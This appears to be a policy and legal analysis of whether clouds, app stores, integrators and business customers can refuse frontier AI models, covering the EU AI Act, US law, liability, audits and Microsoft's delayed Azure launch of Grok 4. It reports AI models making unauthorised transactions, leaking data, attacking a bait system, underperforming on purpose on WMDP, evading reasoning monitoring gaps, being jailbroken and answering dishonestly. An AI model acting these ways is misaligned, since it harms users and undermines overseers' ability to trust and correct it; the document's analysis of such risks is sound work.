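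Refusing Astra would protect a bank from any mistakes the model might make in the bank's own work, but not from criminals who use the model against it. In OpenAI's office tasks, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 4.5%, even with the default instructions on when to ask for approval. Those rates would be intolerable in a payments department, but OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes. Sol did worse on both (7.4% and 8.8%), so a bank that already used Sol and rejected the update on safety grounds would have kept the model that made more mistakes.

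The bank would need error rates for its own tasks and a record of what the model does. OpenAI offers business customers automatic alerts about possible misconduct, but it cannot always explain an alert in detail if it has agreed not to store the customer's data, and a bank may well insist on that. The UK institute also found that OpenAI's API often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long hacking exercises. A bank that monitored those summaries itself could have large gaps in its record.

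A small software firm would more likely read OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary. It includes the main bad news, which is the "Critical" rating and the decline in monitorability. It leaves out Apollo's doubts and the detail that matters most to an integrator, which is that OpenAI does not run its misalignment monitoring on Astra in its Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In the Responses API, OpenAI can monitor requests sent without a persistent conversation, but it cannot link them or pause the conversation automatically.

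OpenAI also adds instructions against deception to all its own products, but a firm that builds on the API would have to write them itself. A one-page list of settings would therefore have been more useful to that firm than a hundred pages of test results.

None of the three had a clear reason in the card to reject Astra outright, but each had reasons to accept it on conditions, such as customer checks, limits on payments or the use of a particular API.

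### The documents that EU law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to give information to companies that intend to build its model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documents must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own legal duties. The duty begins when a company intends to integrate the model, so in principle the company gets the information in time to refuse the model.

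The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information an integrator is entitled to receive. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about its data. The list does not include safety test results or incidents, so it does not entitle an integrator to learn, for example, how often the model deceives its users. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to document their evaluation results for regulators, who receive them on request.

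An integrator could argue that it cannot have a good understanding of a model's limitations without some of those results. The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives that argument some support, since developers that sign it promise to answer an integrator's request for necessary further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. But both the law and the code let developers protect trade secrets, so a reluctant developer may be able to withhold the details of its tests. An integrator that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

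The duty also leaves out some of the companies with the most power to refuse, because they don't build the model into a system of their own. Examples are a cloud provider that only lists a model and a bank that only buys a finished chatbot for its staff. Such companies may have to rely on whatever information they can get by contract.

Regulators can find out much more. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the EU's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order corrective measures. It can fine a developer up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But confidentiality rules cover what regulators learn under Article 53, so regulators cannot simply pass a worrying test result to the companies deciding whether to use the model.

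### The intermediary's own tests

An intermediary can test a model itself, as Microsoft did with Grok 4 in 2025. Its tests can cover its own software, customers and data, which no developer can fully reproduce. Such tests are much worse at finding rare faults.

In OpenAI's coding test, Astra committed serious violations in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. If the same rate held for a software firm's work, the firm could run 1,000 tasks and still have a 53% chance of seeing no violations. It would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For an 80% chance of detecting that Astra was safer than Sol, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 30,000 tasks on each model. People or another model would then have to check the results.

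Searching for dangerous abilities costs more. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000, excluding the cost of running the models that carried out the attacks. A large cloud provider could easily afford this, unlike a small software firm.

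OpenAI's testers could also read the model's full reasoning and the internal rules for its filters, which money would not get outsiders. An ordinary customer who asks Astra to write an attack mostly learns how well the filters work, not what the model could do without them. Repeated attempts may also get the customer's account restricted or banned. To test hacking ability properly, an intermediary needs the developer's permission and special access, so the developer has some control over what the intermediary finds.

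### Incidents and later changes

Incident reports can reveal faults that no one had thought to test for. OpenAI built its bait-system test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on difficult hacking problems. At maximum effort and without its normal safeguards, Sol attacked the bait in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI had already released Sol when it published this result in the card for Astra, a newer model, so customers could use the result to withdraw Sol but not to refuse it at release.

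Intermediaries also learn little from an incident report about how often a fault occurs, and they rely on the developer to notice the incident and disclose it promptly. Australian officials seem to have waited weeks to hear from OpenAI about the medical-data breach, and a customer with no contractual right to be notified might wait longer.

Approval can go out of date even if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI warns in Astra's card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a hosted model can change under the same name. OpenAI also added a warning to the card on 9 September that not observing failures does not prove a model is reliable, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. A hospital that chose Astra in the first week because of its health scores would have relied on the wrong numbers.

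Customers can reduce this problem by asking for a fixed version of the model, notice of changes and time to repeat their tests. Even with a fixed version, the developer can still adjust the filters and monitors around the model.

### Transparency scores and safety rankings

The best-known measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, with IBM first and xAI and the image company Midjourney at the bottom, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The previous edition's average was 58, according to Foxxelabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026).

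The fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive the companies became. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. A low score means that a company has published little, not that its model is unsafe, but it may be a reason for a buyer to ask for more information before signing.

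Private disclosure may be replacing some of what developers used to publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examined 13 organisations and found uneven progress in public reporting, while new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly provide for private disclosure. This could help a large cloud provider that can negotiate access, but it leaves small software firms worse off.

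Some catalogues also rank models for buyers. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft would add a safety category to the leaderboard for models on its cloud, using public tests of hateful language and of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Neither test would reveal that an agent exceeds its instructions. Models may also be able to manipulate their scores. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge, both cut their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model that did this without being told to would rise in a ranking that treats lower WMDP scores as safer.

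### Relying on a shared auditor

Perhaps intermediaries don't need to run general tests of their own. Thousands of companies buy the same few models, so it would be wasteful for each to repeat the search for faults. A developer could give one auditor deep access that it would never give every customer, and the auditor could build expertise that few banks have.

A shared auditor is often more likely to find a serious fault than several companies testing separately. Suppose that four clouds each run quick tests with a 15% chance of finding one. If their tests are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one cloud finds it. An auditor with a 60% chance does better, and can warn all four at once, whereas a cloud that finds a fault may not tell anyone else. But companies that rely on the same auditor also share its mistakes, as they do when they rely on the same system card. An auditor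 could replace most of a cloud's general safety tests, but a bank would still need to test its own product, because a general audit can't show how the model will behave when connected to the bank's payment system.

An audit's usefulness depends largely on who hires the auditor and who sees the results. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical, just as companies could replace critical lawyers once switching became easy. An auditor also needs more time than the three days Apollo had.

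The United States has begun to arrange outside audits. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed to the first deadlines. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the companies may hire their auditors before they have settled those standards.

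In early December it was unclear how much of the audits customers would see, if any. A report that goes only to a company's board or to the government would not help a bank decide whether to use a model. The bank would need to know which version of the model the auditor tested, how much time and access the auditor had, what serious faults it found and whether the developer fixed them. A large cloud provider could demand that information as a condition of listing a model and ask for the right to show it to customers. A small software firm could then read a report that it could not have obtained itself.

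## What the law allows, requires and forbids a refusing company

A bank with good reason to refuse a model still needs to know whether the law allows it to, and what it will owe if it does. The law can put a company in four positions. If the company is free to refuse, the developer cannot win damages from it for doing so. If it has a duty to refuse, it breaks the law by continuing to use or supply the model. If it has a right to complain, it can ask a regulator to investigate the developer. If it had the power to stop a release everywhere, it could block the model on other companies' channels as well as its own.

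No intermediary has the power to stop a release everywhere. The table shows who had the other three powers in December 2026. The duties and the right to complain come from the EU's AI Act.

| Company | Free to refuse | Duty to refuse | Right to complain about a model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud that lists a model | Yes, within competition law and its contracts | No | No |
| App store | Yes in the US; in the EU the largest must apply fair terms | Possibly, for high-risk apps, from December 2027 | No |
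| Integrator | Yes, within its contracts | From December 2027, if its product is high-risk and would break the rules | Yes |
| Business customer | Yes, but it may still have to pay | From December 2027, for high-risk systems that pose a risk | Only if it builds its own system |

The developer can withdraw its own model worldwide, and a government may be able to order a withdrawal within its territory. Whether a data-centre owner could lawfully switch off the developer's machines would depend on its contract with the developer.

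### Refusing to deal under US law

American companies can usually decline to buy, sell or carry a product for any reason. In *Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court described a trader's long-recognised right to choose its business partners. The Court repeated the passage in 2004, as vLex's *Supreme Court Hangs Up On A Call To Use Antitrust Law* notes.

The main exception concerns monopolists. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the basic US competition statute, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding its rivals, and refusing to deal with them occasionally counts as exclusion. The US Department of Justice describes two such cases. Otter Tail, a power company, refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own supply, and the Supreme Court found it did so solely to protect its monopoly. In Aspen, Colorado, a firm that ran three of the four ski areas stopped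 cooperating with the firm that ran the fourth. In 1985 the Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger firm, partly because the firm had offered no efficiency reason for its conduct.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) kept this exception narrow. The ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement, which suggested it was giving up short-term profit to harm a rival. Verizon, a telephone company accused of giving rivals poor access to its network, had never dealt with them voluntarily, so its conduct did not suggest the same motive.

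A developer that sued a cloud provider for refusing its model would therefore struggle to win. It would have to show that the provider had monopoly power, which is difficult when two other large providers sell the same model. It would also have to show that the refusal harmed competition, not just the developer. A bank that buys AI for its own staff faces even less legal risk because it doesn't compete with the developer.

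Google has more reason to be careful, since it sells Gemini alongside its rivals' models. If it had never offered GPT-6 Astra, a refusal would have looked like Verizon's. Now that it has, dropping the model would end a voluntary arrangement with a rival, as the ski company did. OpenAI would still need to prove monopoly power, and Google could defend itself by pointing to a safety standard that it also applied to Gemini. But the distinction has an awkward effect. A company often has its best evidence against a model after trying it, which is also when refusing is easiest to challenge in court. (An agreement among several companies to refuse is riskier still.)

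Explaining a refusal can carry more legal risk than refusing. If a cloud provider falsely tells reporters that a model steals customers' data, the developer may be able to sue over the damage to its business. The provider takes much less risk if it accurately quotes the developer's own system card.

### Section 230(c)(2)

Section 230(c)(2), part of a 1996 US law on internet content, gives online services an extra defence. It protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". An app store that removed an app for producing sexual images of real people would have a strong claim to this protection. A cloud provider that refused a model for deceiving users would have a weaker claim, since the other items on the list describe offensive content, not unreliable software.

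Two decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states suggest how far the defence might extend. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the court used a neighbouring clause on filtering tools to protect an antivirus company that had blocked another firm's program, so the "material" can be software. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), it held that the section does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for competitive reasons. Because Google sells its own models, it would again be in a weaker position than a cloud provider that doesn't.

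Even if Section 230(c)(2) does not protect a company that refuses a model, the developer still needs a valid claim against the company, such as breach of contract.

### When officials ask for a refusal

A public official who wants to stop a model might pressure the companies that distribute it. The First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, limits how much pressure the official can apply.

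The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegation was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

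A governor could urge clouds to drop a model that helps hackers. But if a regulator offered to overlook a cloud's tax violations if it dropped a developer whose political statements the governor disliked, the developer could sue the regulator. Threats that concern only a model's safety are harder to judge, partly because courts have not settled to what extent releasing a model counts as speech.

The rule applies only to officials, so a company is still free to refuse for its own reasons. It may also help a developer less than it seems to. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

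### Suspension, warranty and minimum spending

Even when the law lets a customer refuse a model, its contract can make refusal expensive.

A suspension clause sets out who can pause the service and when. Suppliers of hosted software usually keep the right to cut off customers who misuse it, but they less often let customers stop paying while a fault is being investigated. A buyer can ask for the right to stop paying and tie it to events both sides can check, such as a regulator's order or a failed test on the buyer's own tasks.

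A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. Suppliers commonly promise that a service will work broadly as its documentation describes, but not that its output will be accurate. A system card that discloses a model's faults can therefore help the developer in a dispute. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes made unauthorised transactions in tests. If the model did the same in a bank's payments department, OpenAI could argue that it had warned the bank. The bank would then struggle to show a breach serious enough to release it from the contract.

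The effect of a minimum-spending clause depends on what the customer has promised to buy. Suppose a bank has agreed to spend $6m a year for three years and wants to refuse a new model after the first year.

- If it can spend the money on any of the developer's models, it can stay on the old version and lose little until the developer retires it.
- If it made the promise to a cloud, it can buy a competing model from the same catalogue.
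- If it made the promise to the developer and no longer trusts any of its models, it still owes $12m and must pay for a replacement as well.

A bank that wants to be able to refuse a model should therefore prefer to commit its spending to a cloud provider rather than the developer, even if the developer offers a larger discount.

Cloud providers have contracts with both their customers and the developers whose models they offer. A provider that removes a model overnight may break a promise to give customers notice. If it has agreed to carry all of a developer's new versions, it may also need a contractual reason to decline one.

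### Duties to refuse under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will oblige some companies to turn products away. It divides these duties among importers, distributors and deployers.

An importer is an EU company that puts a foreign company's AI system on the EU market under the foreign company's name. Before doing so, it must check that the maker has assessed the system against the Act's requirements, written the technical documentation, attached the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and appointed a representative in the EU. If the importer has sufficient reason to think that the system breaks the rules or that someone has falsified its papers, *Article 23* (in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act) requires it to hold the system back until the maker has corrected it.

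A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes the system available. Its checks are lighter and mostly concern paperwork. But under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 24*, it must not supply a system it has reason to think breaks the requirements. If it has already supplied one, the distributor must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another responsible company does.

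Deployers must monitor the systems they use. If a deployer has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Public bodies also must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database if the Act requires the system to be registered.

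These duties all apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. They do not apply to a frontier model as such. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that "making available on the market" can refer to a system or a general-purpose model, while the definitions of importer and distributor mention only systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) interprets the Act the same way, and adds that an organisation is a deployer only when it uses a system.

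A cloud that lists GPT-6 Astra for businesses to build on therefore has no duty under Article 24 to refuse it, however badly the model behaves. If the same cloud sells another firm's recruitment tool built on Astra, it is probably a distributor of the tool. The cloud would then have to refuse the tool if it had reason to think the tool broke the rules.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division largely by control. Developers design the model and build in its safeguards, while deployers decide who uses the finished system and for what. This is a sensible reason to make developers responsible for faults in the model, but it leaves out cloud providers' control over access, which they could use even if they can't repair the model.

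Distributors also have an incentive not to investigate safety too closely. Their duty to refuse under Article 24 depends on the information in their possession, so one that runs its own safety tests may have to refuse a system that a competitor without those results could still distribute.

### The later dates

None of these duties applied in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

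If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A firm that sold a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Replacing the tool's model might count as a significant change, so the firm would have a legal reason to reject a new model even if it was safer.

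A new ban took effect on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It includes general-purpose systems that can foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban places few demands on business customers. According to the regulation's twelfth recital, a company may keep using a system for lawful purposes even if the supplier failed to add the safeguards it should have. For example, an advertising agency could keep making product pictures with an image generator that was illegal to sell.

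Integrators will face the strictest duties, because the Act treats a company that builds a high-risk product as its provider. Teichmann notes that such a company must assess risks, document the product and put it through a conformity assessment. If the developer won't supply the information the integrator needs for this, the integrator may have to choose another model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a reseller can take on the same duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.

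### How a complaint works

Article 89(2) of the AI Act already gives integrators the right to complain about a developer, and the European Commission published a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026.

1. *Check who may file.* The Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* reserves the right for downstream providers, the Act's term for integrators. A cloud that only lists the model does not qualify, nor does a bank that buys a finished chatbot. A bank that builds its own assistant on a developer's API probably does.
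2. *Find a breach.* Article 89 mentions any infringement of the Act, but the European Commission limits the channel to Articles 53 to 55. These cover documentation, information for integrators, copyright, incident reports, cybersecurity and, for the most advanced models, the assessment and reduction of serious risks. "This model deceives people" is not enough. The integrator would have to argue, for example, that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk of deception.
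3. *Send the form.* The complaint must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, cite the rules involved and explain why the company qualifies to complain. It can be in any official EU language. The company signs the form, attaches its evidence where possible and emails it to the Commission. It cannot file anonymously.
4. *Wait for the Commission to investigate.* The company receives a reference number, and the Commission tells it if the complaint is ineligible. The Commission can then ask the developer for documents under the power described in the European Commission's *Article 91* page, or test the model itself.
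5. *Comment before the case closes.* The Commission may open formal proceedings that can end in a fine, but a complaint does not oblige it to. If it opens them because of a complaint and later finds no grounds for a fine, it must hear the complainant before closing the case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these investigations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules let the Commission demand far more access than a customer could get. It can ask for the model's weights and source code, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show the testers' activity, which should make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for their tests. If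 the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months.

An integrator that lacks the means to search for rare faults could therefore prompt a regulator to do a much better search. But it would be accusing a company its own product depends on. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission keeps complaint files for ten years after closing them and that the accused developer can get access to them to defend itself. Under the implementing regulation, the developer gets access only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, and the Commission can redact business secrets. The developer may guess earlier who complained, especially if the Commission asks about a problem that only one customer has raised.

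No complaint under Article 89(2) was publicly known in early December 2026, but some may have been made, because the Commission treats complaints as confidential. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

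Companies that cannot use this channel can still complain to the European Commission, which accepts complaints from anyone about certain AI systems, including many that a developer builds on its own model. A bank could use this narrower route to complain that ChatGPT, as a product, broke the Act, but not that OpenAI had failed to assess the risks of the underlying model.

### The power to withdraw a model in the EU

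A complaint can lead to stronger action than a refusal. The European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. The developer risks a fine if it does not comply. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

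On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could use this power to withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, it was new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

A fast-growing developer would probably fear withdrawal more than a fine. The Act caps fines at 3% of the previous financial year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59bn, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not have exceeded about $138m, which is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Because its revenue grew so fast in 2026, a fine in 2027 could be $1bn or more.

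The Commission's order would apply only in the EU, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. The procedure may also be slow compared with the pace of AI releases. A developer gets at least 21 days just to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and OpenAI replaced its shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with a new version in seven weeks. An integrator that needs protection now should therefore refuse the model before filing a complaint.

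### App stores under the Digital Markets Act

A large app store has less freedom to refuse in the EU than in the United States. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets rules for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. (Kraakman uses the word differently.) Article 6(12) requires these stores to give businesses access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

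Apple can still reject an unsafe AI app, but only under a published rule that it also applies to comparable apps. It would struggle to defend banning one chatbot for a fault it tolerated in another. This legal requirement covers app stores, search engines and social networks, so it does not give developers a similar right to a place in a cloud catalogue.

The Digital Markets Act also raises diversion by making a refusal easier to get around. Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to let users install apps from other stores or from the web, though gatekeepers may take measures that are strictly necessary to protect the device. A chatbot that Apple rejected for deceiving its users might not threaten the phone, so Apple could find it hard to stop users from installing it another way.

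General competition law adds a further limit. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The Court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by shutting an app out, even if the app could survive without the platform. The ruling protects refusing companies less than *Trinko* does, but it still lets them refuse an app that would endanger the platform's security.

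### Liability for a defective model

A company that is free to accept a dangerous model may still refuse it for fear of having to pay for the harm it causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens this motive by counting software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. An injured person can claim against the integrator that made the final product, and against the developer if a defective model inside it caused the harm. Neither can use a contract term to exclude this liability. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company's own losses, so a bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account must rely on its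 contract.

Liability can make a model safer without anyone refusing it. Suppose a new model would add €3m to an integrator's profit but carries a 5% chance of injury claims totalling €100m. The expected cost of the claims is €5m, so the integrator is better off refusing the model. If the developer promises to cover 80% of any claims, the integrator's expected cost falls to €1m and it accepts the model. The developer now bears the other €4m, which gives it a reason to fix the model.

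A company gains little protection from liability by keeping quiet about known faults or not reading about them. A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This test does not depend on what the manufacturer itself knew, so an integrator could hardly use the defence for a fault described in the model's system card.

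Cloud providers and app stores face less risk of liability. An ordinary distributor is liable only in limited circumstances, mainly if an injured person asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU and it fails to do so within a month. A cloud provider that sells the product under its own name or imports it takes on more liability.

US law on AI products is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide to proceed. Her son had used a Character.AI chatbot, and she accused Google of supplying a component. The judge did not decide whether either company was liable, but the ruling gave other suppliers a reason to ask what customers were building with their technology.

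### The draft US bills

Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government, rather than clouds or customers, the power to block the release of dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so intermediaries would decide only about models the regulator had already approved. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer would then have a financial reason to fix a model that attacked outside computers, even if every cloud was willing to sell it.

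## Cloud platforms and the delayed launch of Grok 4 on Azure

Cloud companies are largely free to turn a developer away. They can refuse to list its models in their catalogues, or refuse to supply the computing power it uses to train its models and run them for users.

In 2025 Microsoft kept Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, out of general sale on its Azure cloud for almost twelve weeks. Microsoft could withhold only the Azure listing, because xAI trains its models in its own data centre, Colossus.

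### How a model enters a catalogue

Microsoft's catalogue, now called Microsoft Foundry, holds hundreds of models. Microsoft sells a smaller group of them itself, under a single licence and with its own support. Grok belongs to this group, so a customer with a problem goes to Microsoft rather than to xAI. A model can pass through five stages on its way in:

1. Contract. Microsoft and the developer agree on matters such as price, hosting and terms of use.
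2. Testing. Microsoft runs safety benchmarks and red teaming, in which staff attack a model to find its faults.
3. Private preview. A few approved customers try the model.
4. Public preview. Any customer can use it, but Microsoft does not yet present it as ready for large-scale business use.
5. General availability. Microsoft offers it for that use.

Microsoft can halt a model at any stage, and a model can skip a stage. A cloud provider can suspend a model already on sale by first closing it to new customers, then switching it off for existing ones after any notice it has promised. If the model runs on the provider's own machines, switching it off cuts off customers completely because they have no copy of it.

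### From Grok 3 to the posts about Hitler

Grok 3 reached Azure on 19 May 2025, the first day of Microsoft's developer conference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed for the deal, according to Warren's report for The Verge, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (2025). Microsoft offered a free two-week preview and left customers to decide whether to filter the model's answers for hateful, violent or sexual content (*Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

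Microsoft already had a reason to hesitate. A week earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* noted. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

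A worse episode began late on 7 July, when xAI updated the code behind Grok's account on the social network X. Grok then praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI found that it had brought back old instructions, including one not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. The company removed the old code and apologised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model.

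If xAI was right, this fault would not have affected Azure customers, because the bad instructions were in the version of Grok on X. But xAI had lost control of its chatbot's instructions twice in two months, which made it a worrying supplier. It then released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so Microsoft had to find out for itself how the new model behaved.

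### Microsoft's tests and the private preview

Warren's sources told him that Microsoft had been about to launch Grok 4 on Azure when the posts appeared, and that the posts caused alarm inside the company. Its testers spent July attacking the model. One source called some of the early results "very ugly". By 7 August Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers and had announced no date for a wider launch. The company would not comment on the record, so this part of the account relies on unnamed sources.

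Microsoft's own catalogue entry for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), supports the main point, though. It says the company's tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft tested and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft published this warning in September, when it put the model on sale.

The general release of Grok 4 on Azure came on 29 September, 82 days after xAI's own. Grok 3 took slightly longer to reach Azure, from February to May, but xAI and Microsoft presumably needed much of that time to agree their first deal. For Grok 4 they already had a deal and the launch was close, so the tests are a much more likely cause of the wait.

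*Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced the formal general availability of Grok 4 on 27 February 2026, more than seven months after xAI launched the model. But any Azure customer had been able to use it since September 2025.

Microsoft also let customers buy a similar model before the delay ended. It was selling Grok 4 Fast by 24 September, five days before it opened Grok 4 to everyone. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the cheaper model's reasoning was close to Grok 4's. Grok 4 Fast may have done better than Grok 4 in Microsoft's tests, but no published result shows that.

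### What changed before the release

The public record shows a delay and a stronger default filter. It does not show that Microsoft got xAI to change the model.

Microsoft made the clearest change. Its content filter had been optional for Grok 3 but was on by default for Grok 4, according to its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. The announcement also says that Microsoft and xAI had worked together for a month "to enhance responsible design" and would continue to harden the model. It does not describe any fixes to the model, though xAI may have made some privately.

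xAI had added safeguards of its own. It changed Grok 4's instructions in July, telling the model among other things not to rely on what Musk or xAI had said, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, it published the missing safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that tells the model to refuse seriously harmful requests and warns it about jailbreaks, along with filters that block requests about subjects such as biological weapons.

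Microsoft's tests could have prompted some of this work, but so could the public criticism or the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August. Most of the month that Microsoft described also came after xAI published the card.

xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests, even when testers tried to jailbreak it, but Microsoft found it unusually easy to jailbreak. The companies used different tests, and the safeguards may also have differed. xAI credits much of its result to the system prompt, which is separate from the model and isn't automatically included when another company hosts it. Microsoft told customers in its catalogue to supply safety instructions themselves, which suggests that xAI's were not built in. A cloud provider that relied on xAI's figures could therefore have sold a less safe version than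 the one xAI had tested.

xAI reported that, even with the prompt, Grok 4 gave dishonest answers to 43% of the questions in a test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. A content filter that looks for hate or violence would not catch a dishonest answer that contains neither.

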